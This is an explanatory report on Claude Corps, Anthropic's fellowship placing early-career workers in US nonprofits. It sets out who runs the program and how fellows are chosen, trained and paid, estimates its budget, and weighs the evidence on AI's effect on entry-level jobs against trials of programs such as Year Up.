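# Claude Corps: Anthropic's fellowship placing early-career workers in US nonprofits

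## What Claude Corps is and who runs it

Claude Corps is a paid one-year fellowship that places early-career workers in US nonprofits, where they help staff use Claude, a family of AI models. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops and sells Claude, announced the program on June 11, 2026 and committed an initial $150 million to it. The company plans to train 1,000 fellows and place them with at least 400 nonprofits, which it calls host organizations, or hosts. The fellows start in three cohorts between October 2026 and August 2027.

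A fellow's job is mostly to build things. The sample projects in Anthropic's *Prospective Hosts*, a Q&A for nonprofits, include a tool case managers use to match clients to training programs and an intake screener that routes a legal aid clinic's callers by type of problem.

Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Corps*, sets two goals for the program. Hosts should gain "valuable tools and systems", and fellows should gain AI skills that serve them in their later careers. The program could meet one goal without the other. A fellow might build a forecasting tool that a food bank uses for years but few employers care about, or learn a great deal from a project that the staff drop the month after she leaves.

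Anthropic also wants the program to grow far beyond 1,000 fellows. It plans to release some of the underlying technology so that others can run similar programs, and it hopes for versions in other countries. In *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*, Gamboa (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the company will evaluate Claude Corps after its first year and then decide whether to continue and expand it. The first cohort's year ends in October 2027, but the last and largest cohort starts in August 2027, so all 1,000 fellows will have started before an evaluation can include any completed fellowships.

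### The three organizations

Anthropic pays for the program, sets its overall strategy and supplies expertise on Claude. Siblings Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now president, founded the company with five others in 2021. They set it up as a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that mean to balance profit with a social purpose. Investors valued it at $965 billion by the time Claude Corps launched. According to Anthropic's *Prospective Fellows*, its employees share the work of interviewing applicants with CodePath and also work with hosts that want a fellow but have not yet found a project for one.

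CodePath, a San Francisco nonprofit that teaches computer science to college students, recruits, trains and employs the fellows. Many of its students come from low-income families or are the first in their family to attend college. Michael Ellison, its chief executive, recalls in *Introducing Claude Corps* that he and two co-founders started it in 2017 with 15 students in one classroom. He says it now has more than 40,000 students and alumni from over 1,000 colleges and universities, and that 40 percent of the students come from households that earn under $50,000 a year.

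CodePath, which trains the fellows, had worked with Anthropic before Claude Corps. In the fall of 2025, more than 100 CodePath students tried Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on open-source projects. In February 2026, four months before Claude Corps launched, Anthropic (2026) announced a partnership under which CodePath would redesign its curriculum around Claude and Claude Code for more than 20,000 students. The two would also jointly research how AI is changing the way people learn to program. CodePath may still teach the fellows well, but this agreement means it isn't neutral about Anthropic's products.

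In other respects the program is new for CodePath, which until now has mainly taught college students to write software. Fellows need no degree or coding experience, and CodePath has to employ them as well as teach them. Ellison told Gamboa that he had long thought about redesigning AmeriCorps, the federal agency for volunteer service, to account for AI. The Trump administration had made deep cuts to the agency the year before.

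CodePath is the fellows' employer of record, meaning that it legally employs and pays them while the host organization directs their daily work. It handles payroll, benefits and tax forms. A supervisor at the host chooses the projects, holds regular check-ins and gives feedback, much as with any other member of staff. If a placement goes wrong, CodePath makes the final decision on employment matters, and it may find the fellow another host and the host another fellow. A small charity gets a full-time worker for a year without adding anyone to its own payroll, and it owns whatever the fellow builds. It also has to maintain those tools by itself after the year ends, which could be the harder part.

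The third partner, Social Finance, is a nonprofit and registered investment advisor that manages the philanthropic capital for Claude Corps and leads the assessment of results. It pays each host a single $10,000 grant toward hosting costs and seeks further philanthropic and public money for expansion. Social Finance reports that it has mobilized more than $500 million over fifteen years for education, job training, health and housing. It also manages a $100 million Google-backed fund for skills training.

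Social Finance's last two tasks, measuring the results and courting new funders, are in tension because funders will be easier to attract if the results look good. The evaluation may still be fair, since Social Finance promotes its "rigorous measurement" and has a reputation to protect. But the tension is a good reason to make the methods and underlying figures public. CodePath and Anthropic plan to publish what they learn from each cohort through a joint research arm called the Knowledge Network, though that information would also come from people who run the program.

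A host signs separate agreements with Anthropic, CodePath and Social Finance. The Anthropic agreement covers participation in general, Claude licenses and technical support. The CodePath agreement covers supervision, time sheets and other terms of the fellow's employment, and the Social Finance agreement covers the grant.

Anthropic and CodePath differ on who designed the program. Anthropic says that it leads the overall strategy. CodePath, a nonprofit, calls itself the "program architect" in *Claude Corps* and describes the strategy as joint work. Funding is probably a better guide to who holds power, and Anthropic provides all of it in the first year.

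### The first hosts

Anthropic named 19 hosts at the launch, and their work varies widely. The Montgomery County Food Bank in Conroe, Texas, supplies more than 100 local pantries and partner agencies north of Houston. The Reef Environmental Education Foundation in Key Largo, Florida, runs underwater surveys to protect reefs and manages large sets of marine data. The YMCA of Greater Charlotte serves nearly 300,000 people a year. Anthropic's *Claude Corps* also lists an art museum in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and the International Rescue Committee, a New York organization that helps refugees and other people in war and crisis.

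Their goals for a fellow vary just as much. The food bank hopes to understand its donors better and to forecast distribution. RAINN, which supports survivors of sexual violence, wants to expand its secure, private tools for survivors faster so that its staff can spend their time with people in crisis. Pacific Community Ventures, which works with small businesses in what it calls underestimated communities, wants to improve the models it uses to judge loans. A fellow's mistake there could lead to someone being denied a loan.

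The launch group is not representative of American nonprofits, though. Code for America and Code the Dream already build software. Sound Off, which connects service members with counselors and peer support, said at the launch that it had invested in AI since the current models emerged. Gamboa reported that StriveTogether, a Cincinnati network that helps young people toward better economic opportunities, already used AI to analyze some of its data. This is to be expected, because Anthropic picks hosts partly for their readiness to adopt AI. If these organizations do well with their fellows, it will be hard to know whether a small charity with basic technology would have done as well. The remaining hosts, of which there will be at least 381, may be quite different.

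### The setting in June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Corps on June 11, ten days after announcing that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the first formal step toward selling its shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). On June 10 it had published two sets of policy proposals, introduced in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The introduction said that AI might come to act as a general substitute for human labor, and that some displacement of workers "may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology". In it, Anthropic pledged $200 million for research on policies to deal with this and $150 million for a fellowship program that it did not yet name. Dario Amodei published an essay alongside the proposals, which Huamani (2026) described in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*. He warned that AI could disrupt the labor market more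 deeply and for longer than earlier technologies did.

Claude Corps launched ten days after Anthropic's filing for a share sale, which raises the suspicion that the program is publicity, but the dates alone can't settle that. The NonProfit Times' *Anthropic Launches ‘Claude Corps’ With $150M Pledge* reports that the announcement surprised several nonprofit technology executives, though they had known such a program was coming. Work on it must also have started before the filing, because a partnership of three organizations with 19 hosts could not have been arranged in ten days. Anthropic may still have chosen the launch date with the share sale in mind.

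Claude Corps's thousand fellowships cannot offset even the smallest rise in unemployment that Anthropic's proposals consider, and Anthropic does not claim that they would. US unemployment stood at 4.3 percent in the latest figures before the launch, and the mildest of the proposals' three scenarios puts it at roughly 5 percent. In a labor force of about 170 million, that difference is more than a million people. Anthropic presents the fellowships as a possible foundation for "something much larger", a model for spreading AI's benefits during a period of economic change. The case for Claude Corps as a response to job losses therefore rests mostly on whether it works well enough to be worth copying.

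### What "works" would have to mean

Ellison writes that CodePath's students earn 20 percent more on graduation than the typical computer science graduate. That could be true and still reveal little about CodePath's courses, because students who sign up for extra courses are probably more driven than average and might have earned more anyway. Measuring a program's effect requires an estimate of the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people or organizations without the program. Claude Corps raises the same problem, since it selects fellows for drive and quick learning. Suppose 85 of 100 fellows hold good jobs a year after they finish, and 80 would have found such jobs anyway. The program's effect is then only five jobs. Nobody can observe the 80 directly, but a randomized trial can estimate it. Researchers randomly assign suitable applicants to the program or to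 a comparison group, then follow both groups. Since only chance separated the groups at the start, a later difference in jobs or pay that is too large to be luck can be credited to the program. The same method would work for measuring the program's effect on the nonprofits that host fellows.

There are four main positions on Claude Corps. Its backers say that it helps young workers, who get a salary, training and a year of experience at a time when AI threatens the jobs they might have started in, and that it helps nonprofits, many of which cannot afford technical staff. A skeptic can point out that it also spreads Anthropic's product, since a nonprofit has to subscribe to Claude for Nonprofits, the company's discounted plan, before it can host a fellow. The fourth position comes from Bella DeVaan, who directs the Charity Reform Initiative at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive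 research organization. She told Gamboa that the public, not AI companies, has to determine what those companies owe. Her objection would stand even if every fellowship went well. The other three positions depend on the facts of the program, and all three can be true. A food bank, for example, might gain a great deal from its fellow and therefore find it hard to stop using Claude.

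## How fellows and hosts are chosen, trained and paid for

How much a food bank gains from its fellow depends first on who that fellow is and what she learns before she arrives.

### Getting in

Applicants must be at least 18 when their cohort starts and have the right to work in the US for the full year without an employer's sponsorship. Work permission tied to a student visa doesn't count, which excludes many international students. Anthropic wants people at the start of their careers, such as those finishing a degree or trade program, leaving the military, or in a first full-time job. Current students can apply, but the company advises against it for anyone who would still be studying full time during the fellowship.

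The application begins with two free online courses from Anthropic, AI Fluency and Claude 101, which CodePath estimates take about 6.5 hours in total. Applicants upload their certificates with a short form and two short written answers, one about something they did for a community without being asked and the other about a time they used AI to get something real done. The courses give applicants a preview of the training. They probably also reduce the number of applicants, since few people who are sending out dozens of job applications will spend most of a working day on one.

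Applicants who pass this stage get a take-home assessment, a set of realistic tasks, some of them technical, to complete with AI tools. Next comes a 25-minute video call with a recruiter, and then a final round of two back-to-back 20-minute video interviews. The first covers a workplace scenario, and the second covers the applicant's background and reasons for wanting the job. Anthropic selects for five qualities: comfort with AI tools, quick learning, clear communication, self-direction and a record of acting on social problems. Interviewers can judge how someone communicates from these 65 minutes of conversation, but they will have to rely mostly on the take-home to judge how well an applicant works with AI.

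In *Anthropic is committing $150 million to place AI fellows inside U.S. nonprofits*, Cabili (2026) wrote that the program sets a low bar for entry. That fairly describes the formal rules at launch, but CodePath now asks for more. Applicants to the third cohort must show something they have built that other people used, such as a website, an automation or a dashboard, and must have community or nonprofit experience. Volunteering counts, and people without coding skills can use AI tools to build a simple app. Still, someone who has worked night shifts since high school may have had little time to volunteer or build anything.

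### Matching

Selected fellows meet two or three hosts, and each host interviews two or three finalists for each place. Both sides then rank their preferences. Anthropic and CodePath base the matches on how well the fellow suits the project, how far away she lives and whether the interest is mutual. Fellows with deeper technical backgrounds go to the more technical projects. Anthropic doesn't explain how it combines the rankings, or what happens to a fellow if none of the hosts she meets wants her.

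Location could be a problem for some fellows. They name the regions they prefer, and the organizers try to place them near home, but everyone must be willing to move. A fellow who wants to stay in Ohio could be sent to Key Largo to build software for counting fish. Each fellow must also pass a background check before starting, and hosts that work with vulnerable people can add their own screening.

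### Three weeks of training

The fellowship year opens with two weeks of online training called Foundations. Fellows set up their accounts and take more of Anthropic's courses, including one on Claude Code, mostly at their own pace. They then attend Basecamp, a mandatory week of in-person sessions. The first Basecamp was scheduled for the week of November 2, 2026, in San Francisco, with host representatives also attending.

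At Basecamp, fellows learn to write good prompts and to build tools with Claude's API, the interface other software uses to send requests to the model. They also learn to run evaluations, testing how often a tool gives acceptable answers before anyone relies on it. This may be the most important skill for a fellow who later builds an intake screener for a legal aid clinic. A screener that sends one caller in twenty to the wrong service could look fine in a demonstration, and only a test on many cases would expose the problem.

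The three weeks of initial training come to about 120 hours, which is very little for someone who has never programmed. The plan makes sense only if Claude does most of the coding and the fellow keeps learning on the job. Anthropic sets aside about five hours a week for training during the rest of the year, a total of more than 200 hours, so most of a fellow's formal training takes place after she starts work at the host.

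### The year at the host

*Claude Corps Fellow*, a job ad from the nonprofit CodePath, describes the work in more detail than Anthropic does. A fellow starts by finding out what the host needs, talking to staff and looking at how they already use AI. She then builds tools in short stages, some ambitious and some as simple as a tracker or a dashboard. She also trains her colleagues, aiming to make three or four of them the people others go to with questions about AI. Before she leaves, she writes instructions for running each tool and sits with the person taking it over as they try to break it.

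CodePath also expects a fellow to tell a manager "we shouldn't build that" when it is true. This is good advice, but a 22-year-old in her first job will find it hard to follow, especially if the manager named that project in the host's application. It would help to talk to someone outside the host, and each fellow meets weekly with a CodePath mentor and a small group of other fellows. She can also bring technical problems to office hours with Anthropic's staff. Hosts can change course too, since Anthropic tells them to treat the first project as a starting point and expects some of the most valuable projects to emerge months into the year.

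A host can expect roughly 1,500 hours of project work from each fellow. A full-time year has 52 weeks of 40 hours. Foundations and Basecamp take three weeks, and a second in-person gathering later in the year takes another, which leaves 48. CodePath offers paid holidays and "flexible" time off but doesn't say how many days. If vacation, holidays and illness take five weeks, 43 remain. The fellow spends five hours of each week on training and 35 on projects, for a total of 1,505 project hours. Those hours include learning how the organization works, training colleagues and writing instructions, so she will spend much less than 1,500 hours building.

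The job ends after 12 months and doesn't turn into a permanent post at CodePath. Fellows leave with a reference and a portfolio that should include at least one project they ran from start to finish. Anthropic encourages hosts to hire their fellows but doesn't require it, and many small charities will find it hard to match the $85,000 pay.

### What a host takes on

A nonprofit can apply to host a fellow in about 30 minutes. It has to be a 501(c)(3), the tax category for most American charities, and a Claude for Nonprofits customer. It names a supervisor for the fellow and a sponsor, a senior leader who champions the fellowship inside the organization. *Claude Corps Host Organization Application*, Anthropic's worksheet for applicants, says the two should ideally be different people, though a small organization may use one person for both. The form covers how many people the supervisor already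 manages, whether the nonprofit has hosted interns or AmeriCorps members before, how its staff use AI now, and one or two problems a fellow could work on.

The question about the supervisor's workload is sensible, because a new worker with a busy manager can easily lose direction. A charity with five employees can apply, and the fellow's supervisor there may well be the executive director, who also raises money and deals with the board.

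Anthropic gives the most weight to enthusiasm when it chooses hosts. It also looks for a clear idea of the fellow's role and some readiness to use AI, and it wants a spread of regions and fields across the hosts. If more qualified nonprofits apply than a cohort can take, Anthropic carries the remaining ones over to the next cohort without a new application, but unsuccessful fellowship applicants have to reapply.

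After selection, a host signs its three agreements and works with Anthropic to define the first project. It gives the fellow a laptop, an email address and access to the systems and data she needs, though it decides how much she can see. During the year its obligations are as follows:

- a check-in between supervisor and fellow every week
- time sheets for CodePath every two weeks
- a short survey every month
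- an online meeting with other hosts every quarter
- a representative at two week-long gatherings, with travel and lodging covered

It also has to plan for how the work will continue after the fellow leaves.

The paperwork is light by the standards of grant-funded programs, and the monthly surveys could become useful data on how projects develop. The supervisor's time is a larger burden on the host. Social Finance's *Building AI Leaders for the Public Good* describes the placements as coming "at no cost to the host", which is a slight overstatement. Suppose a host has two fellows, as Anthropic recommends, and the supervisor spends two hours a week on each. Over 43 weeks, that is 172 hours. If the supervisor costs the charity $50 an hour in pay and benefits, the total is $8,600, not including laptops.

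The $10,000 implementation grant would roughly cover this, but every host gets the same amount, whether it takes one fellow or the maximum of four. A host with four fellows has $2,500 for each, which may not cover much more than the equipment.

### Pay and the budget

Fellows earn $85,000 a year. As full-time CodePath employees, they also get medical, dental, vision, life and disability insurance, a 401(k) retirement plan and paid time off. The salary is the same everywhere, so a fellow at the food bank in Conroe, Texas, will be able to buy a good deal more with it than one at the International Rescue Committee in New York.

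Fellows who have to move get a one-time relocation payment for expenses such as movers, flights, a security deposit and the first month's rent, but not later rent. CodePath's job ad at the launch promised this support to fellows placed more than 100 miles from home. Neither Anthropic nor CodePath has published the amount. It could matter a lot to the applicants CodePath most wants to reach, since someone with no savings can't easily pay a deposit in a new city before the first paycheck.

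Each fellow also gets up to $2,500 in Claude subscriptions and API credits, or about $208 a month. In the launch post, Anthropic calls this "an expansive Claude token budget". It may be plenty for a fellow who uses Claude to write code and documents, but a tool that hundreds of a charity's clients use every day could use it up quickly.

The $10,000 grant goes to the host, as Anthropic and Social Finance both state and as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* (Gamboa, 2026). Cabili wrongly reported that each fellow would receive it on top of the salary. That error makes the fellowship look better paid than it is and would add $6 million to the cost of the program.

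Anthropic has not published a budget for Claude Corps, but its published terms allow a rough estimate. The Associated Press reported that the $150 million commitment includes the fellows' pay, the grants and the credits.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 1,000 fellows × $85,000 | $85.0 million |
| Implementation grants | 400 hosts × $10,000 | $4.0 million |
| Claude credits | 1,000 fellows × $2,500 | $2.5 million |
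| Everything else | What remains of $150 million | $58.5 million |

The first three figures could be slightly off. Anthropic promises at least 400 hosts and tells applicants that most hosts have two fellows. If every host had two, there would be 500 hosts and the grants would cost $5 million. The credits may cost less than $2.5 million, because not every fellow will use the full amount and Anthropic is supplying its own product. Neither change would much affect the last line.

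That $58.5 million, or $58,500 per fellow, has to cover benefits, payroll taxes, training, travel, relocation, staff and evaluation. An employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes is 7.65 percent of salary, or about $6.5 million. If benefits cost 20 percent of salary, which is a guess, they add another $17 million, leaving about $35 million. Even if travel and relocation cost $10,000 per fellow, about $25 million would remain for recruiters, mentors, course designers, administrators and the evaluation.

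So the commitment looks large enough to pay for both what Anthropic has promised and a serious evaluation. Lack of money would be a poor reason for Social Finance to publish only survey averages and success stories.

Claude Corps costs $150,000 per fellow in total, or $100 for each of a fellow's 1,500 hours of project work. A nonprofit could hire an experienced freelancer at that rate, at least in some parts of the country. The comparison is a little unfair because part of the $150,000 pays for the fellow's training and first job, which a freelancer's fee would not. But if the fellows gained little from the program, it would be an expensive way to give nonprofits technical help.

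### What has changed since the launch

Anthropic and CodePath have changed several of the rules since June, and some of their older pages still carry the original ones.

The biggest change is to the limit on experience. At launch, applicants had to have less than two years of full-time work experience. By November 22, 2026, Anthropic's Q&A for applicants said there was no limit. The launch post still gave the two-year limit on November 3, even though the same paragraph already gave the second cohort's updated start date. Someone with three years of experience who reads only the launch post will think she can't apply.

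The new rule's practical effect is unclear. Anthropic still describes the fellowship as a first step for people starting their careers, and CodePath still requires fellows to be at that stage. The rule might just extend eligibility to people who have spent three or four years in their first full-time job. If it lets in many people with more experience, the program will probably add less to their careers, since they are more likely to find good work without it.

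The second cohort's start has moved from January 2027 to March 8, 2027. The application worksheet had offered hosts January 25 as one possible date, and Anthropic's Q&A for hosts still listed January on September 10. By November 3, the launch post listed March. Neither Anthropic nor CodePath explains the change on its program pages. The partners may have needed more time to find 300 fellows and their hosts, or wanted to learn more from the first group, or both.

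The delay is probably good for the program. The first fellows were due at their hosts around November 9, so the old timetable would have given the organizers 11 weeks of experience with placements, including Thanksgiving and Christmas, before the second cohort began. They now have 17 weeks, which is still short but long enough to find out that a training session doesn't work or that supervisors are struggling, and to fix it for the next 300 people. The second cohort's Foundations runs from March 8 to 19 and its Basecamp from March 22 to 26.

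The worksheet also lists September 28, 2026 as a possible start for the first cohort, though elsewhere it gives October 19. The September date looks like a leftover from an earlier plan. The third date on the list, August 29, 2027, is a Sunday, so it may have been a placeholder. Anthropic now promises only "August 2027" for the last cohort.

Remote work is a smaller change. Anthropic presented Claude Corps in June as full-time and in-person, but it told fully remote nonprofits that they could apply for the 2027 cohorts, and the host worksheet mentioned a possible remote option. By November the company had confirmed some remote placements for the second and third cohorts, though fellows can't count on getting one. The option should help people who can't move, for example because they look after a parent, but only if the matching takes their situation into account. For now, they still have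 to say they are willing to relocate.

The application rules have become stricter in one respect. CodePath's launch job ad listed having built something and having spent time around nonprofits or public service as signs that an applicant "may be a good fit". Both are requirements for the third cohort. Earlier applicants may have needed much the same experience to be selected, so the change could save time for people who had little chance anyway, but it could also discourage people who would have done well.

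The application window has also grown. Applicants for the first cohort had just over five weeks, from June 11 to July 17. Applications for the third cohort opened at the end of September, and CodePath will accept them until January 31, 2027. An August start suits students who graduate in the spring, since they can apply during their final year, but it suits unemployed people much less because someone who applies in January needs another source of income for seven months.

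Together these changes will make the cohorts harder to compare. Suppose that 80 percent of the first cohort and 90 percent of the third find good jobs afterward. The training might have improved, but the third cohort could also contain more experienced people, all of whom had built something before they applied. To separate the two explanations, Social Finance would need to record each fellow's experience and skills at the start.

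### The first cohort

If the timetable held, the first cohort of about 100 fellows started Foundations on October 19, 2026, and had been at their hosts for about four weeks by early December. Neither Anthropic nor CodePath appears to have published how many people applied, who the fellows are, which nonprofits are hosting them or what they are working on.

The available coverage of individual hosts dates mostly from the launch. In *MONTGOMERY COUNTY FOOD BANK CHOSEN TO BE HOST ORGANIZATION FOR CLAUDE CORPS*, Hardcastle (2026) told listeners of a Texas radio station on June 25 that the food bank had been selected. He relayed a report from another local outlet, which had drawn on a June 11 news release. Reports like this confirm that a nonprofit agreed to take part, but they can't show whether a fellow has arrived.

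Anthropic opened applications for hosts on June 11, 2026, and its target was 400 nonprofits over the following 12 months. It had named only 19 by June 15, when Bowden (2026) wrote in *CodePath Partners With Anthropic to Launch Claude Corps* that more than 400 had "signed on" as hosts. That claim may also lead readers to think the program is further along than it is.

The 19 hosts can't be the whole first cohort, because it has 100 fellows and no host may take more than four. That requires at least 25 hosts, or closer to 50 if most take two. It also isn't clear that all 19 are in the first cohort, because Anthropic's launch post covered all three cohorts.

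The lack of results is no cause for suspicion after only four weeks, which included Thanksgiving. Fellows who started in November may still be learning basics such as where their host keeps donor records. The partners may also want to protect the privacy of people in their first jobs. But the number of applicants and the list of hosts are different, because neither depends on how the placements turn out. The number of applicants would show how selective the program is, and the list would show whether Anthropic has moved beyond large or technically strong nonprofits. Anthropic told nonprofits it would notify the first hosts in late August, so it has probably had that list for more than three months.

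## The case that it helps young people whose first jobs AI threatens

The first fellows have no results yet, so the case that Claude Corps helps young workers has to rest on changes in entry-level jobs and the results of similar programs.

### The argument

Beginners usually learn a job by doing its simpler parts. A junior programmer fixes small bugs, and a junior analyst cleans up figures that a senior colleague then checks. If AI can do that work more cheaply, employers have less reason to hire beginners, who then miss the practice that prepares them for the harder parts. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, cites Dario Amodei's May 2025 prediction that AI could wipe out roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

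In its launch post, Anthropic writes that AI companies have a responsibility "to invest directly in the workers absorbing the change". Its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) also urges companies that adopt AI to retrain their staff and redesign early-career jobs around it. A fellowship is an early-career job of this kind, since the host takes on a beginner because of AI.

Ellison, CodePath's chief executive, makes a more hopeful argument. He was in and out of homelessness between the ages of five and twelve, and he credits technology and entrepreneurship with changing his life. He thinks a motivated beginner with the right training can now use AI to build what once took a senior engineering team. Such a person needs a chance to prove it. CodePath's annual report for 2025, *Engineering the Future of AI Native Tech*, describes many students who can code but have no clear proof that they can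 ship real software, while internships are scarce. A year of finished projects would give them that proof, which another course might not.

These two arguments partly conflict. If AI makes beginners as productive as Ellison says, employers should want more of them, and those beginners would need less help from Anthropic. CodePath's annual report cites an estimate that AI created about 119,900 jobs in 2024 and eliminated 12,700. The arguments are compatible if AI helps the young people who learn to build with it and hurts many of the others. Claude Corps would then be useful to the extent that it moves people into the group that benefits.

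The fellowship is also an imprecise way to make amends to workers whom AI has harmed, because Anthropic doesn't ask applicants whether they have lost a job or an offer because of AI. Someone whose employer stopped training customer service staff gets no priority over a graduate with three job offers.

### Are entry-level jobs disappearing?

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. The August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take on, a measure of their exposure to AI, and compared employment across the groups for workers of different ages.

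Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore at 89 percent of its 2022 level instead of the 110 percent it would have reached had it kept pace, a shortfall of 19 percent. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent, so a general slump in those occupations probably doesn't explain the decline among younger workers.

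Employers mostly did this by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs. This pattern fits the case for Claude Corps, because the fellowship offers a way into work and does nothing for people who already have jobs.

The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it as an aid. This slightly complicates the case for Claude Corps, because a fellow who automates a charity's intake process may remove the routine work that its next beginner would have learned from.

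There are several reasons for caution about how much of the gap AI has caused:

- The gap shrinks a lot after an adjustment for education. Young people's employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with college degrees cuts this to about 9 points. Adding interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8, which could be chance.
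- Exposed and less exposed occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic.
- The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which has too many large firms and too many exposed occupations.

The education result is hard to interpret. The market for young graduates may be weak for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors accept that both are possible. They also find a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which is some evidence that the problem isn't limited to graduates.

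Interest rates are a popular alternative explanation, since they rose sharply in 2022 and companies often respond by hiring less. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, February 2026) argues that rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. The shortfall has also kept growing since rates peaked, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. (The 16 percent in the November 2025 version of the study came from a different method, so it isn't comparable with the 19.) Still, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reaches no definitive conclusion about whether AI is the cause.

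Other research finds little effect on workers as a whole. Total employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to studies by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and colleagues that also found no widespread decline in exposed jobs. In the government's monthly household survey, the gap in unemployment between the most exposed occupations and unexposed ones has hardly changed since ChatGPT came out. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in exposed occupations has averaged about 14 percent below its 2022 level, but that drop is barely statistically significant. Some of the young people who didn't start such jobs may have stayed in their old ones or gone back to school.

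SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the US and the UK. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory agrees this hiring has softened over the past year. Fortune also noted that markets and workers need time to adjust, and Amodei expects AI to move faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. These concerns apply even if employment eventually recovers because cheaper work creates more demand for it, as people often argue.

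It has probably become harder for young people to get into exposed jobs, and AI is probably part of the reason, though nobody knows how large a part. The 11 percent fall over three and a half years is far smaller than the fall of one half that Amodei forecast by 2030. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks the payroll figures, so it should show whether the gap keeps widening while the fellows are at work.

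The payroll study also gives some support to the idea that work experience is worth more than a course. Young people's employment fell in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge people pick up through practice and mentorship. A year at a host should provide some of that practice, though how much will depend on who else works there. At a food bank where nobody else builds software, a fellow can learn a great deal about running the charity but will have to learn engineering from Claude, her CodePath mentor and her own mistakes.

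### Trials of training with a placement

Year Up is the best-tested program that resembles Claude Corps. It gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of technical training and then a six-month internship in information technology or finance, with a weekly stipend. Abt Global, a research firm, ran a randomized trial with 2,544 young adults. Abt Global found that the Year Up group earned on average nearly $8,000 (33 percent) more than the control group in the fifth year and $8,251 (30 percent) more in the seventh.

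These are very good results for a training program. Fein and Dastrup (2022), in *Benefits That Last*, also found that participants were better able to handle a $400 emergency and relied less on public benefits and debt. They estimated the net return to society at $2.46 for each dollar the program cost. The earnings data came from government wage records, so the result doesn't depend on which participants answered a survey.

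Other trials have had less consistent results. CLEAR, the US Labor Department's clearinghouse for employment research, describes a trial of WorkAdvance, a program that trained people for jobs in a particular industry. Researchers randomly assigned adults who were unemployed or earning low wages to the program or a control group at four sites, including Per Scholas, a nonprofit in the Bronx. In *Employment and earnings effects of the WorkAdvance demonstration after seven years*, the research organization MDRC concluded that such programs can raise earnings in the longer term but that not all of them do.

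Anthropic reads the evidence in much the same way. Its policy framework calls the evidence on traditional government retraining mixed and says that shorter programs with ties to specific employers have produced significant gains. It isn't clear that Claude Corps belongs with the successful group. It differs from Year Up in most respects apart from its total length:

| | Year Up | Claude Corps |
|---|---|---|
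| Who can join | People aged 18 to 24 with a high school credential | Adults at the start of their careers |
| Training before placement | Six months | Three weeks |
| Placement | Six months, at major firms | About 11 months, at nonprofits |
| Pay | Weekly stipend | $85,000 salary |
| Cost per person | About $28,290 | $150,000 |
| Employers' share of the cost | 59 percent | None, apart from hosting costs |

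The last row may matter most. Employers pay Year Up about $16,700 for each intern, according to Social Programs That Work's *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*, which also describes Year Up. A firm that pays this much for an intern probably has a job in mind for her if she does well. A nonprofit might be delighted with a fellow it gets for free but have no money to keep her. Its interest is also weak evidence that other employers would pay for the same work.

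The difference in pay makes the fellowship year a clear gain for almost anyone who gets in, but it will make the following years look worse. Year Up's gain of $8,251, or 30 percent, implies that the control group earned about $27,500 in the seventh year and participants about $35,800. A fellow's salary is more than twice that, though inflation may account for some of the difference. Many fellows will probably take a pay cut when they leave. That wouldn't mean the program had failed, as long as they earned more than they would have without it.

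A deeper problem is that these trials all ended before ChatGPT came out. Year Up raised earnings by getting people into entry-level jobs in information technology and finance, and these may be among the jobs AI is now closing off. The stronger the evidence that AI is shrinking entry-level hiring, the less reason there is to expect Year Up's results from a program that starts in 2026.

CodePath could reply that fellows are training for new work that AI creates. Its annual report cites a PwC estimate that workers with AI skills earn 56 percent more than others. But people with AI skills probably have other advantages, so a beginner who learns those skills shouldn't expect the same premium. No trial has tested whether a year of building AI tools leads to a better job.

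### What CodePath's own results rest on

The other evidence backers can offer is CodePath's record with its students. CodePath reports on its website that its students earn a median of $95,000 in their first year, $20,000 more than other computer science graduates, and are three times as likely as the national average to land a tech job. Ellison adds that they are eight times as likely to work at the country's most competitive engineering organizations, though he doesn't say compared with whom.

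The pay and employment figures in CodePath's annual report come from an internal analysis in March 2026. CodePath states there that the findings are "correlational, not causal" and that a more careful study may produce lower estimates. It left out this caveat in its news announcement of the same figures.

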